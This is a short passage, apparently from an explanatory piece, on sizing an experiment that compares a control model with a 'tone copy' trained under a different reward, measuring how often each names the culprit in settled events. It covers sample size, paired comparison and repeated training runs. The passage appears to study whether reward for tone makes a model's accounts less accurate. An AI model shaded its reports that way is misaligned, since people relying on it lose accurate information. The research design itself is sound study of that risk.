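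The experiment would need more events than the three-model example. If the control named the culprit in 80% of settled events and the tone copy in 70%, 100 events would probably be too few to detect the drop. About 300 settled events would give roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting it, and somewhat fewer might be enough if the researchers compared the copies event by event. They would also need to train each copy several times with different random starting points, since two runs with the same reward can produce different models. They could do all of this with a small open model, though a result from one small model might not hold for the largest ones.
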